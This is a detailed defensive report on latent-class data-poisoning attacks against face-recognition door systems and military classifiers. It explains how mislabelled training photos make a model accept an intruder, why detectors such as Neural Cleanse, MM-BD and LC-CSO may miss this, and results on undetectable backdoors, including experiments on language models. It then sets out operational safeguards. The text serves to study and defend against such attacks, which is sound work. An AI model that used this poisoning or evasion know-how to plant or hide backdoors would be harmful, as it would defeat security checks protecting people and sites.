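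The method first trains a classifier that may decline to answer when it is unsure. If it declines too often, even after training on more data, the developer suspects a hidden class and looks for a new kind of measurement, such as a CT scan. The developer tries several kinds on a limited budget, repeatedly dropping the less useful half, and trains a new classifier with the best one. The first classifier still handles the cases it is sure about and passes the rest to the new classifier. Cases that the new classifier also declines may belong to the hidden class.

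In their 2020 draft, Zhang, Zhao and Zhou test this on handwritten digits, among other data. Accuracy rose from 57 to 87 per cent with the least informative measurements and the largest budget, but there was no gain with the most informative measurements.

A latent class attack would probably never trigger the search. The method assumes that confident answers are safe and that poor performance reveals the hidden class, but a poisoned classifier performs well and may be very confident that Boris is Anna. The missing information also differs, since a doctor cannot see the cancer without a scan, whereas Boris's photograph already shows that he is not Anna. An extra measurement might still help with vehicles, where a thermal image could separate two types that look alike in an ordinary photograph.

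### Honest mistakes in face collections

Developers build large face collections by searching the web for people's names, and the results include many wrong pictures. In *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied two such collections for closed-set label noise, which they call "label flips", and open-set label noise, which they call "outliers". Dai and colleagues list the noise in MS-Celeb-1M, an influential collection of ten million pictures, at about 50 per cent.

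Cleaned versions are much better but still imperfect. Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Different Defects, Different Effects*, audited MS1MV3, a refined descendant with 5.18 million pictures in 93,431 folders:

| Defect | Amount found |
|---|---|
| Folders that share a person with another folder | 3,850, or 4.1% of folders |
| Drawings, statues and other pictures that are not photographs of real people | About 51,000, or 1.0% of pictures |
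| Pictures with a second prominent face | About 12,000, or 0.2% of pictures |

The audit shows that labels remain unreliable after cleaning. But it did not count folders that contain two people, which is the fault a latent class attack creates, so it does not show how many innocent folders look like Anna's. It also confirms that accuracy reveals little about labels, since merging the divided identities raised average accuracy only from 97.20 to 97.23 per cent.

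Accidents can produce the same pattern as an attack. *A Method for Curation of Web-Scraped Face Image Datasets* (2020) describes a folder for the athlete Ma Long that contained pictures of his teammate Zhang Jike. In another case, a woman nearly always appeared in photographs with her partner, and the researchers suspected that the software kept picking his larger face. If he had no folder of his own, he would be a latent class created by accident.

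Searching for exact copies can reveal some labelling mistakes, because if the same picture appears under two names, at least one label is wrong. Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues (2024), in *Double Trouble?*, found duplicates in all five face collections they examined, with hundreds to hundreds of thousands in four of them. The search would not reveal Boris's mislabelled pictures if they appear only in Anna's folder.

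Most cleaning relies on a face recognition model. The 2020 curation method removes pictures with low average similarity to the rest of their folder. *Dataset Cleaning* (Varkarakis and Corcoran, 2020) combines automatic comparison with human work and lists mislabelled pictures in CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures. The developers of WebFace260M, which has 260 million pictures, grouped the pictures in each folder and kept only the largest group. If a third of the pictures in Anna's folder showed Boris, and he looked unlike her, this would remove his pictures whether they were there by accident or design, but if more than half showed him, it would remove Anna's instead.

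A developer who only wants a clean model can therefore treat honest and deliberate errors alike, but an investigator has to tell them apart. If 1 per cent of the folders in MS1MV3 contained a second person by accident, the investigator would have to find a single poisoned folder among more than 900 with honest errors.

A published cleaning procedure does not guarantee a clean collection either. WebFace260M's developers reported removing people who also appeared in well-known test collections, using a similarity limit of 0.7. Dai and colleagues still found 148 people from IJB-C whose similarity to someone in the cleaned data exceeded that limit, and human reviewers who checked samples confirmed most of the matches they could judge. Dai and colleagues could discover this because they had the pictures, which a company that buys a finished face-recognition system usually does not have.

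## Can a poisoned classifier be recognised after training?

An operator without the training data may still have the model file and can take a few clean photographs of each employee. Post-training detection has to find the poison using only these. Most methods look for signs of a trigger, which a latent class attack doesn't have. LC-CSO, a method designed for latent classes, did better than two older detectors on small picture collections. There are too few published tests for an operator to know how far to trust it, and none of them used faces.

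### Searching for a trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, treat a backdoor as a shortcut. In a model with a backdoor for "Anna", a small patch turns a picture of anyone into "Anna", whereas a clean model would need a much larger change. The method takes each class in turn as the suspected target. It searches for a patch Δ and a mask *m*, which sets how strongly the patch covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The altered picture is

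*x*′ = (1 − *m*) ⊙ *x* + *m* ⊙ Δ

where ⊙ means multiplying number by number. The search minimises

penalty(*x*′) + λ|*m*|

over a set of clean pictures. The penalty is the usual training penalty for not giving the suspected label, |*m*| is the total size of the mask, and the method adjusts λ so that the patch works on more than 99 per cent of the pictures. It then compares the mask sizes of all the classes and flags any that is unusually small.

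In tests, the detection method caught all six models with backdoors, four of which recognised faces, and passed the clean versions. However, on a face classifier for 1,283 people, it flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor along with the one that did.

Boris's face does not work like a patch, because using it to get the classifier to label Carl's photograph "Anna" would mean covering most of Carl's face with Boris's, about as big a change as covering it with Anna's. Wang, Yao and colleagues exclude this kind of attack from their definition of a backdoor, giving the example of a picture of Barack Obama labelled as Bill Gates. Zhu, Ning and colleagues later reported that trigger-based detectors also fail when an attacker targets a few particular samples without planting a trigger.

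### Searching for an overconfident class

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) makes no assumption about what the trigger looks like and needs no clean photographs. For each class, the method starts from 30 random images and alters them to make the margin as large as possible. The margin is the score of that class minus the highest score of any other. The method then compares the largest margin with those of the other classes, and flags the model as poisoned if the chance of such a value in a clean model is below 5 per cent.

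The method relies on overfitting. An ordinary backdoor repeats the same pattern in every poisoned picture, and the model learns it so thoroughly that it becomes abnormally confident about the target class. Photographs of Boris, however, vary in pose, light and expression much as Anna's do, so training should make the model no more confident about his face than about hers.

### Taking away a class's own features

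Both detectors compare classes with one another, but clean classes also differ. An employee who looks unlike everyone else may produce a large margin without any poison, which can cause a false alarm or hide a weak backdoor in another class. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) therefore suppress the features that legitimately belong to a class before measuring how suspicious it is. They presented this technique (CSO) at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

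The reasoning is exact for a linear classifier, which scores an input *y* for class *i* as *w*ᵢ · *y*. Under some common training methods, the weights *w*ᵢ are a weighted sum of that class's training examples. If those examples are all clean, an input perpendicular to every one of them scores zero. The target class's weights also include the poisoned examples. Unless these are weighted sums of the clean ones, they have a component perpendicular to the clean examples, and an input in that direction still gets a positive score.

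A deep network is not linear, so in practice CSO only discourages overlap. It adds a penalty to the detector's search that grows as the features of the image it is searching for align with those of a few clean pictures of the suspected class. Yang and colleagues tested it on backdoors that made a model label one CIFAR-10 class as another. When the trigger was a small patch, adding CSO to MM-BD raised the detection rate from 66 to 96 per cent and the share of clean models that passed from 86 to 96 per cent. When the trigger slightly warped the whole image, the detection rate rose only from 0 to 20 per cent.

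### How LC-CSO works

*A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* adapts the technique by suppressing the features of all known classes at once. The resulting method, LC-CSO, searches for an image whose internal features resemble none of the known classes but which the model still confidently assigns to one of them. No such image should exist for a clean model. If a model has learned to call Boris "Anna", an image with some of Boris's features might meet both conditions.

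The method splits the network after its last convolutional layer, which is the last layer to process the image as a grid. The list of features at that point is *h*(*x*), where *x* is the input image. The remaining layers turn *h*(*x*) into a share for each class. The operator supplies 30 clean images per class.

Only some features matter for recognising Anna, so the method learns a mask *v*ᵢ for each class, with a number between 0 and 1 for every feature. It chooses the mask that minimises the following quantity, added up over the clean images *u* of the class:

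penalty(*v*ᵢ ⊙ *h*(*u*)) − penalty((1 − *v*ᵢ) ⊙ *h*(*u*))

The penalty is again −log of the class's share. The total is low when the features the mask keeps are enough to recognise Anna and the features it removes are not. The class centroid μᵢ is the average of *v*ᵢ ⊙ *h*(*u*) over the 30 images, and it gives the direction of Anna's own features.

The alignment penalty for a searched image *x* is its average cosine with the *K* centroids, counting negative cosines as zero:

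*C*(*x*) = [max(0, cos(*h*(*x*), μ₁)) + … + max(0, cos(*h*(*x*), μₖ))] / *K*

An entropy term measures how undecided the model is. If *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the shares of the classes, it is

*H*(*x*) = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ)

which is 0 when one class has the entire share and highest when all the shares are equal. The search alters *x* to minimise

*C*(*x*) + β*H*(*x*)

with β set to 0.0005. With nine classes, *H* is at most log 9, or about 2.2, so the entropy term never adds more than about 0.001. The search therefore mostly moves away from the known classes, with a slight push towards a confident answer.

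A search like this can get stuck, so LC-CSO runs it from 64 starting points. It discards every result in which the largest share is below a confidence limit, and takes the lowest *C* among the rest. If that value is below a threshold, the method flags the model and names the class assigned to that image as the target. If all 64 results are discarded, the model passes.

### A toy case

Suppose a network has just three features, at right angles to one another, which correspond to the faces of Anna, Carl and Boris. No feature can be negative, and the list of features always has length 1. A clean model trained on Anna and Carl has these weights:

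*w*(Anna) = (4, 0, 0)

*w*(Carl) = (0, 4, 0)

An input along the Boris direction has the features (0, 0, 1). It scores 0 for both employees, so each gets a share of 50 per cent. An input needs a cosine of at least 0.55 with Anna's direction to give her a share of 90 per cent. Averaged over the two classes, that makes *C* at least 0.27.

Now suppose the poison has changed Anna's weights to (4, 0, 4). The same input along the Boris direction scores 4 for Anna and 0 for Carl, so Anna's share is

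exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(0)) ≈ 0.98

Its *C* is still 0, because it has nothing in common with either employee. A threshold of 0.1 would separate the two models.

| Model | Anna's weights | Anna's share along the Boris direction | Lowest *C* with 90% for Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (4, 0, 0) | 50% | 0.27 |
| Poisoned, Boris looks unlike Anna | (4, 0, 4) | 98% | 0 |
| Poisoned, Boris resembles Anna | (4, 0, 1) | 73% | 0.16 |

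A lookalike would be harder to detect, as the last row shows, because most of his face already lies along Anna's direction. Training therefore needs to add only a little weight outside it.

The toy case would give a less clear result if its features did not have a fixed length or could be negative. If they could have any length, the clean model would give the list (1, 0, 100) 98 per cent for Anna with a *C* of only 0.005, because scores grow with length while cosines depend only on direction. If features could be negative, an input pointing directly away from Carl would get the same share with no penalty. In a real network, the limited range of pixel values also limits the features, but not to a fixed length. A clean model may therefore classify some images confidently with a fairly low *C*, and the operator needs to know how low is normal.

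### How well did it work?

The researchers tested LC-CSO on the 90 poisoned and ten clean models they had trained for each dataset, and they report the area under the ROC curve (AUC). A detector set to be more sensitive catches more poisoned models but also flags more clean ones, and the ROC curve plots one rate against the other. The AUC normally equals the chance that a random poisoned model gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

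| Detector | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| MM-BD | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| LC-CSO | 0.89 | 0.77 |

The test was stricter than usual, because a detection counted only if the detector also named the right target class. If the researchers drew the curves by that rule, blind guessing among nine classes would score about 0.06, so even 0.36 would be well above chance. In that case, both older detectors also named the right class for more than half of the CIFAR-10 models.

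That is surprisingly good for methods that look for triggers, possibly because the target class had twice as many training images as any other. Wang, Xiang and colleagues warn that a severely unbalanced training set can make even a clean model overconfident about one class. LC-CSO might benefit from the imbalance too. Researchers could check by running LC-CSO on clean models trained with twice as many genuine images in one class as in any other.

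The design choices made a modest difference on CIFAR-10. Comparing the searched image with every clean image separately, instead of with the centroids, lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.84. Removing the entropy term lowered it to 0.85, and making the term 20 times stronger lowered it to 0.81.

Ten clean models are very few for estimating an AUC. Each one accounts for a tenth of the AUC, so one unusual model could shift it by up to 0.1. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent margin of about 0.08 either way on CIFAR-10 and 0.13 on TinyImageNet. The true margins are probably wider, because many of the poisoned models share a latent class and are not independent. LC-CSO's lead over MM-BD is therefore much more certain on CIFAR-10 than on TinyImageNet.

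### What can the reconstructed images show?

When LC-CSO raises an alarm, it also has an image that set it off. A search that changes pixels directly often ends in fine-grained noise that means nothing to a person. The researchers therefore build the image from waves of different frequencies and weaken the high ones, which favours smooth shapes. Apart from a cap at the lowest frequencies, a wave of frequency ρ gets the weight

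κ = 1 / ρ^α

where a larger α gives a smoother image.

On CIFAR-10, models with aeroplanes as the latent class often produced cross shapes resembling a fuselage and wings. Frogs gave green textures, ships gave triangles like sails, and deer gave shapes like horns. These images suggest that the search had found features of the latent class and not just a flaw in the model, though the researchers point out that the images are not recovered training pictures.

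The researchers knew which class they had hidden when they described these shapes. They do not report testing whether people who did not know the class could name it, or comparing the images with reconstructions from clean models. For a face classifier, the most one could reasonably hope for is a blurred face that does not look like Anna. That would be a reason to investigate the model, but hardly enough to identify Boris.

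### Would it work on a classifier at a door?

To use LC-CSO, an operator would first need a threshold. The published study gives no values and describes the threshold only as a reference. The natural way to set one is to run the method on clean models for the same task, but an operator who has a clean classifier for the same employees could install that classifier instead. The MM-BD study makes this point about detection in general. Nobody has tested whether a threshold from one set of people, or one kind of network, works for another.

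False alarms could also be a serious problem. With ten clean models, the researchers can measure the false alarm rate only in steps of 10 percentage points. Suppose one in 100 supplied models is poisoned, and a detector catches 80 per cent of the poisoned models but also flags 10 per cent of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag eight poisoned ones and 99 clean ones.

Some false alarms would come from legitimate variety within a class. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data. For example, it found that a model trained on an untouched image collection could label other pictures "tennis ball" when a tennis ball was added to them. At the office, the model may have learned Anna's face with and without glasses. If all 30 of the operator's photographs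 show her without them, her face with glasses might look like an undeclared class. The clean photographs would need to cover each employee's usual variations.

The number of staff also matters, because *C* is an average over all the classes. If the centroids are at right angles, an ordinary photograph of Anna that matches her centroid exactly has a *C* of 1/*K*, which is 0.11 with nine classes but only 0.005 with 200. With 200 classes, even normal photographs would have a *C* close to zero, making it hard to tell a poisoned model from a clean one. Real centroids overlap more than this, but the formula would probably still need changing, perhaps to use the largest cosine instead of the average.

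The published tests of LC-CSO used a high poisoning rate, and it is also unclear how well the method would work at a lower one. Trigger detectors do much worse when the rate is low. According to Yang and colleagues, the developers of one such detector, UNICORN, reported that it caught 95 per cent of small-patch backdoors at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent. When Yang and colleagues tested it at 0.1 per cent, it caught 54 per cent.

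No one has published a test of LC-CSO against an attacker who knows about it. Yang and colleagues did test the original CSO this way. They made a trigger from pieces of a dog's face and chose "dog" as the target class, so that the trigger and the class shared features. CSO still detected at least 90 per cent of these attacks. This is encouraging, but a latent class has no trigger, and the toy case suggests that an attacker could make detection harder by choosing a target who resembles the intruder.

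Many door systems could not use LC-CSO at all in its present form, because it needs both the model's internal features and a fixed list of classes. An operator could build a classifier on top of an embedding model from the enrolled staff, but this is untested. (The rank check and the comparison of two models, both described earlier, are designed for faults in embedding models.)

### Backdoors that no test can find

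Even a much better detector would miss some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application so that the classifier approves it.

If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, the company can plant such a backdoor in any classifier. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model gives a different answer from the original. The proof assumes, as most cryptography does, that some calculations are easy to carry out but infeasible to reverse (one-way functions).

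When the bank can examine all the weights, the proof covers only two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer whose weights start as random numbers. The company tampers only with those random numbers, and the bank cannot detect this even if it has the training data. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are infeasible to solve. For the other, it assumes that a small pattern planted in random data is hard to find.

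These proofs do not cover a latent class attack. They require a supplier who controls the training or the finished model, and an input altered with a secret key, whereas Boris relies on false labels and his own face. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because of the spectral method of Tran and colleagues. But that method needs the training data, so an operator who has only the model cannot use it.

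*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that ordinary pretrained networks don't meet the conditions of the proof about visible weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a similar result for deep networks whose first layer is random and frozen, whose later layers roughly preserve distances, and whose inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are. Under these conditions, even someone with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the altered model from an honestly trained one.

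Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor lets its owner change an input greatly while the output barely changes. In a system that compares embeddings, two very different pictures could therefore match, but only if the owner had used the secret to alter one of them. Bogdanov and colleagues also criticise one of the 2022 constructions because someone without the key could find alterations that are at least as strong.

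In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) reaches a more favourable result for defenders when the attacker works only through labels. If a model can learn a secret rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

Experiments on four language models supported this. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85 to 93 per cent accurate. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all the positions, both the models and the reconstructions stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

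By the same reasoning, a latent class cannot be a cryptographic secret, because anyone with enough labelled photographs of Boris could train a model to recognise him. But an operator who does not know that Boris exists has no such photographs, and Kaneko states that the proof concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor is present.

It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate this with a program that adds numbers but gets 15 per cent of sums wrong. A user can disguise each sum with random numbers, work out the intended answer from the results, and take the majority answer over several attempts, so that an error in one particular sum no longer matters. To do something similar for a machine learning model, they have to assume that the correct answers roughly follow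 a simple mathematical rule, such as a linear function, but the identity of the person in a photograph is unlikely to follow such a rule.

A simpler approach is to run the model on several noisy copies of the input and combine its answers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain that this fails if the attacker has corrupted the answers for all nearby inputs. A latent class attack would have much the same effect, because the model has learned to label both a photograph of Boris and the photographs that resemble it as "Anna".

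## What should an operator put in place?

No available test can show that a supplied model is free of a latent class, so an operator has to plan for one that goes undetected. At a door, the most useful safeguard is the ordinary practice of asking everyone for a card and comparing each face only with the cardholder's record. An intruder whom the system misidentifies as Anna then also needs Anna's card. Other safeguards make poisoning harder to carry out or easier to discover, but each stops only some attacks.

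Nobody has tested these safeguards against a latent class attack at a real door, so the effects described here are mostly inferred from how the attack works.

### At enrolment

Good enrolment protects the record against samples from a second person.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it does not stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised capture on the site's own camera | Swapped, masked or blended pictures | A corrupt supervisor | A few minutes per person |
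| A check that all samples show one person | A record shared by two people | Close lookalikes, or a record that shows only the intruder | False alarms that someone has to clear |
| Approval by a second employee | One corrupt insider | Two insiders who cooperate | Another employee's time |
| A digitally signed record | Changes made after the signature | False samples already in the record | Keeping the signing key safe |

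If two employees each spend five minutes on every enrolment, Anna's office needs about 33 hours of staff time to enrol 200 people. The employees can compare the pictures by eye. A web service with millions of accounts would need software such as the enrolment detectors described earlier.

A system that updates its records after enrolment needs a rule to restrict those updates. For login systems that do this, NIST requires a limit on the time allowed for adaptation. In the attack with printed glasses, each new sample only had to resemble a record that earlier samples had already changed. The operator can make this harder by also comparing every proposed update with the original, supervised samples. Boris's undisguised face would fail that comparison however much the current record had changed. A partly disguised sample might still pass, so the record could still move part of the way towards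 his face. The drawback is that Anna has to enrol again in person when her appearance changes a lot.

None of this helps if the model itself confuses the two people.

### In the data and the model

For a site that trains its own classifier, the simplest precaution is to divide the work of collecting and labelling photographs. One person takes the photographs, the staff database supplies the names, and neither the photographer nor the developer can rename a file alone. An insider would then need an accomplice to file one person's photographs under another's name. A small firm may not have enough people for this.

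The NSA guidance recommends a signed, append-only ledger of the training data, in which whoever changes a file signs the new version. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the whole database. With a cryptographic hash for every file, the check would expose a picture that someone swapped later, including one at a web address that had changed owners. But a signature shows only who filed a picture and whether it has changed since. If a dishonest labeller labels a photograph of Boris "Anna" and signs it, every check will pass. The ledger would still help an investigator find the labeller, which may deter dishonest labelling.

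The same guidance suggests adding clean examples until they outnumber the poisoned ones. Suppose Anna's folder holds 50 pictures of her and 50 of Boris. Adding another 450 pictures of Anna would reduce his share from 50 to 9 per cent, but they would not contradict the label on his pictures. It would be better to compare the pictures within each folder using a separate face model.

An operator that buys a finished model depends on its contract. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* describes a defender who lacks "data rights" because the training set is someone else's property. A supplier may have good reasons to refuse access, since the pictures show real people. The operator can still ask for:

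- a statement of whether the supplier trains on customers' pictures
- notice before each change to the model
- results for test photographs that the operator chooses
- a right for an independent auditor to search the training data after an incident.

These terms may raise the price or rule out some suppliers. The NSA guidance also recommends formal certification that data and models are free from "known compromised data". A supplier that doesn't know about Boris could honestly sign this, so the right to an audit is probably more useful.

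The operator should also keep earlier versions of the model, with their hashes, where the people who train or install new ones cannot alter them. If the operator returns to an old classifier, it will not recognise employees who joined after it was trained. An old embedding model produces lists of numbers that cannot be compared with records from the new one, so the operator must recompute the records from stored photographs or enrol everyone again. If the supplier's first version already contained the fault, the operator has no clean version to return to.

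### A card before the face

Suppose the poison has worked perfectly and the system mistakes every picture of Boris for one of Anna. The poison could be in the model or in Anna's enrolment record. A door that identifies people by face alone will let Boris in, because the system searches all 200 records and matches him to Anna's.

If the door reads a card first, the system compares the person only with that cardholder's record. The poison has made Boris match Anna and nobody else, so if he uses Carl's card, the system treats him like any other stranger.

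| What Boris brings | Face alone, searching 200 records | Card plus one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No card | Admitted as Anna | Refused |
| Carl's card | Admitted as Anna | 1 chance in 10,000 |
| The card of a random employee | Admitted as Anna | About 1 chance in 200 |
| Anna's card | Admitted as Anna | Admitted as Anna |

The third row is almost entirely the chance that the random card is Anna's:

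1/200 + (199/200) × (1/10,000) ≈ 0.0051

A card also limits an intruder who works at the site. A face-only door may mistake Boris, a cleaner, for Anna and let him into the server room. A door that also reads his card compares his face with his own record and gives him only his own permissions.

The card gives no protection if Anna lends it to Boris, and less protection if he can copy it. Some older cards only transmit a fixed number, which a cheap device can record. NIST's login rules count a physical object as proof of identity only if it proves possession of a secret, and a door card should meet the same standard. A card also helps less if the poison has made Boris match many people's records. If he matched 50 of the 200 records, a card stolen at random would have a one in four chance of working for him.

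Readers and cards cost money, and a comparison will sometimes reject the right person. NIST recommends a false non-match rate below 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, about ten of Anna's 200 colleagues would fail their first attempt each morning. NIST also requires a non-biometric alternative for every user. In an office, this might be the reception desk, but staff there would have to check identity just as carefully. Otherwise Boris could show Anna's card and claim that the camera never recognises him.

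The number of attempts matters too, because a poisoned system may accept Boris only some of the time. If it accepts him on 20 per cent of independent attempts, his chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

after *n* attempts, or 36 per cent after two and 67 per cent after five. NIST permits five consecutive failures before a delay of at least 30 seconds, but ten if the system has an adequate check for fake faces. That makes sense against masks. For Boris, who needs no mask, the higher limit raises the chance to 89 per cent. An operator worried about poisoning should set a lower one.

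### Liveness checks and unfamiliar faces

A liveness check has to tell genuine subjects from fakes. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024), which set certification rules for login devices, call this presentation attack detection. Boris shows his own live face, so a check that works correctly will pass him to the recognition model.

NIST recommends that fewer than 7 per cent of impostor attacks get past the check in testing. Even a check with a perfect result would not stop Boris, but the operator still needs it, because without it an intruder could use a picture of Anna without poisoning anything.

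Rejecting unfamiliar faces, usually called open-set recognition, deals with classes that were absent from training. Boris is a stranger, but his face was in the training data under Anna's name.

In the toy network with three features, the poisoned model assigned Anna a 98 per cent share when shown Boris's face, whose features are (0, 0, 1). Raising the acceptance limit from 85 to 95 per cent would therefore still let him in, and it would turn away more staff.

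A system can instead measure how close the visitor's features are to those of known employees. The result then depends on which pictures supply the reference:

| Source of Anna's reference features | Average features | Boris's cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| New, supervised photographs of Anna | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| The poisoned folder, half of it Boris | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.71 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the check would reject Boris if it used the first reference and admit him if it used the second. An operator should therefore build the reference from fresh photographs, never from the training folders. The photographs must cover the normal variations in Anna's appearance, or the system will reject her when she changes her glasses.

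This might work in a real classifier, since the CIFAR-10 network trained on arbitrary pairs of classes kept the features of the two classes in each pair separate. However, nobody has tried it on a latent class of faces. It could not work on an embedding model with merged classes, because that model gives both people nearly the same features.

### What a second model adds

A second recognition model can reject Boris if its training data did not contain the same poison. The NSA guidance recommends combining several distinct models because the poison may affect only some of them.

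Suppose every model has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of 5 per cent, and poison in one of them makes it accept Boris every time. If the models' errors are independent, the results for an office of 200 are:

| Rule for opening the door | Chance of admitting Boris | Staff refused at first attempt each day |
|---|---|---|
| One model, which is poisoned | Certain | 10 |
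| Two models must both accept | 1 in 10,000 | About 20 |
| Two of three models must accept | About 1 in 5,000 | 1 or 2 |

A third model costs more but makes the door easier to use. Real errors are correlated, because a dark or blurred picture is hard for every model. The two-model rule would therefore refuse fewer people than the table suggests, and the three-model rule would refuse more.

Models from different companies may still share a weakness. Both companies could have started with the same public model or trained on the same scraped pictures, so the operator has to ask where each model and its training data came from. A second model also gives no protection if Boris's photographs are in Anna's enrolment file and both models make her record from that file, because both records would then mix the two faces.

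### Friend-or-foe systems

An army can limit the harm from a poisoned classifier by requiring separate confirmation before treating a vehicle as friendly. The confirmation should come from something that doesn't depend on the training labels, such as a position report or a transponder that answers a coded radio signal. If the classifier labels a vehicle friendly but there is no such confirmation, the army would treat the vehicle as unknown and have a soldier check it.

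This rule should control the alarm, not a weapon, because friendly equipment breaks down. If a drone sees 400 friendly vehicles a day and 2 per cent of them have a faulty transponder, the soldier gets eight extra alerts a day, and nobody should fire on those eight vehicles. Confirmation can also mislead if an enemy drone arrives when a friendly one is due, as may have happened at Tower 22.

If the army adds a second sensor, its training data should be labeled by different people from those who labeled the first sensor's, so that one false label does not affect both models. Extra sensors add expense and weight, and the army has to decide what to do when their results conflict.

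Human confirmation has a gap that is easy to overlook. If a person reviews only the objects that the system calls hostile, nobody ever sees the foe that it calls friendly. The army would have to send reviewers a random sample of "friendly" results too. With a 5 per cent sample, the chance that a reviewer sees at least one of 30 pictures of the new vehicle is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

The reviewer should judge the picture before seeing the classifier's label, because a confident label may influence the answer. Even then, someone who has never seen the new vehicle may not recognise it as hostile.

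### After the door opens

The operator can check the access log for conflicting entries. If the log shows Anna entering at 9.02 and again at 9.40 with no exit in between, either one of the two visitors was not Anna, or she walked out behind a colleague without being recorded. This check requires readers at the exits. The operator can also compare the log with staff holidays and with entries at distant sites.

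Boris can avoid these contradictions by coming in the evening, after Anna has gone home. Sending a message to her phone after every entry in her name would be an inexpensive way to detect this. But she might stop reading the messages, and they are useless if she is helping him.

Captured pictures are better evidence. Anna's office records about 1,000 entries a week if each employee enters once on each working day. A reviewer who compares a random 2 per cent of them with the enrolment photographs looks at 20 pictures a week. If Boris comes once a week for a year, the chance that at least one of his visits falls in the sample is

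1 − 0.98⁵² ≈ 0.65

Software could compare every picture, but it must use a different model from the one at the door, because the poisoned model would again misidentify Boris as Anna.

Keeping the pictures intrudes on people's privacy. NIST's login rules, by contrast, require a system that uses login samples to update a template to erase those samples immediately afterwards. An employer that stores a picture of every entry needs a deletion date, strict control over who may look and a legal basis for keeping the pictures. Deleting them sooner limits the loss of privacy but leaves less to examine if the fault is discovered late.

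### When the operator suspects poisoning

The operator should first copy the model file, the training data, the enrolment samples and the logs, because retraining the model or enrolling Anna again can remove both the fault and the evidence of how it arose. Someone outside the team that handles this data should hold the copies.

The operator should then stop the system from unlocking doors for Anna's face and give her another way in. If the system instead alerts a guard when it recognises her face, the guard may catch the intruder on the next visit. If the fault could affect many people, the operator may have to switch off face recognition and rely on cards and guards.

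Next comes the question of what went wrong. The investigator enrols Anna afresh under supervision and compares several pictures from the suspicious visits with the new record, using both the door's model and one from another supplier:

| Door's model, new record | Other model, new record | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No match | No match | The old record contained the intruder's samples |
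| Match | No match | The door's model confuses the two people |
| Match | Match | They look alike, or both models share a fault |

The second result does not prove sabotage, because a clean model can also confuse two particular people. But the investigator now has a picture of the intruder, which was not available before the incident. The investigator can use a clean face model to search the training data for that face, or the supplier can do the search if the contract requires it. Pictures of him labeled as Anna would explain the error, and the ledger would show who added them.

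To repair a mixed record, the operator only needs to enrol the person again. If the classifier was poisoned, the operator needs to correct the labels and retrain from a version that predates the false pictures, because Neves's simulations suggest that continuing to train on clean data may not be enough. Before reopening the door, the operator should test the repaired system on the intruder's pictures and check other files that the same person handled. The operator should also correct the log, since Anna may otherwise be blamed for what Boris did.

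### What official texts require or advise

NIST describes its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2) as voluntary guidance. It is meant to provide a common vocabulary and inform later standards. The March 2025 edition predates the name "latent class attack", but an operator could still use its definition of data poisoning in a contract, as long as the contract separately mentions tampering with enrolment records.

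NIST's digital identity rules, SP 800-63-4, come closest to the card-and-face arrangement because they allow biometrics only together with a physical authenticator. They also ban voice comparison and require a protected channel between the sensor and a central system. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the certification body Kantara has added injection attack detection to its criteria. In such an attack, someone bypasses the camera and feeds images into the system electronically, which Boris does not need to do either.

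These rules have two gaps. First, they cover access to government information systems over networks, not entry to buildings. Second, they require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better, measured on "zero-effort" impostors, who make no attempt to imitate anyone. Boris is such an impostor at the reader, but the rate is an average over many people, so a system could meet it and still admit him.

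The US and allied guidance on AI data security is advisory. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The guidance covers both the data and the model, but an operator who relied on its monitoring advice would probably miss a latent class. It treats slow changes in a system's performance as probable drift (the natural ageing of a model) and abrupt, dramatic changes as a likelier sign of attack, whereas the poison in the CIFAR-10 experiments barely changed accuracy on clean inputs.

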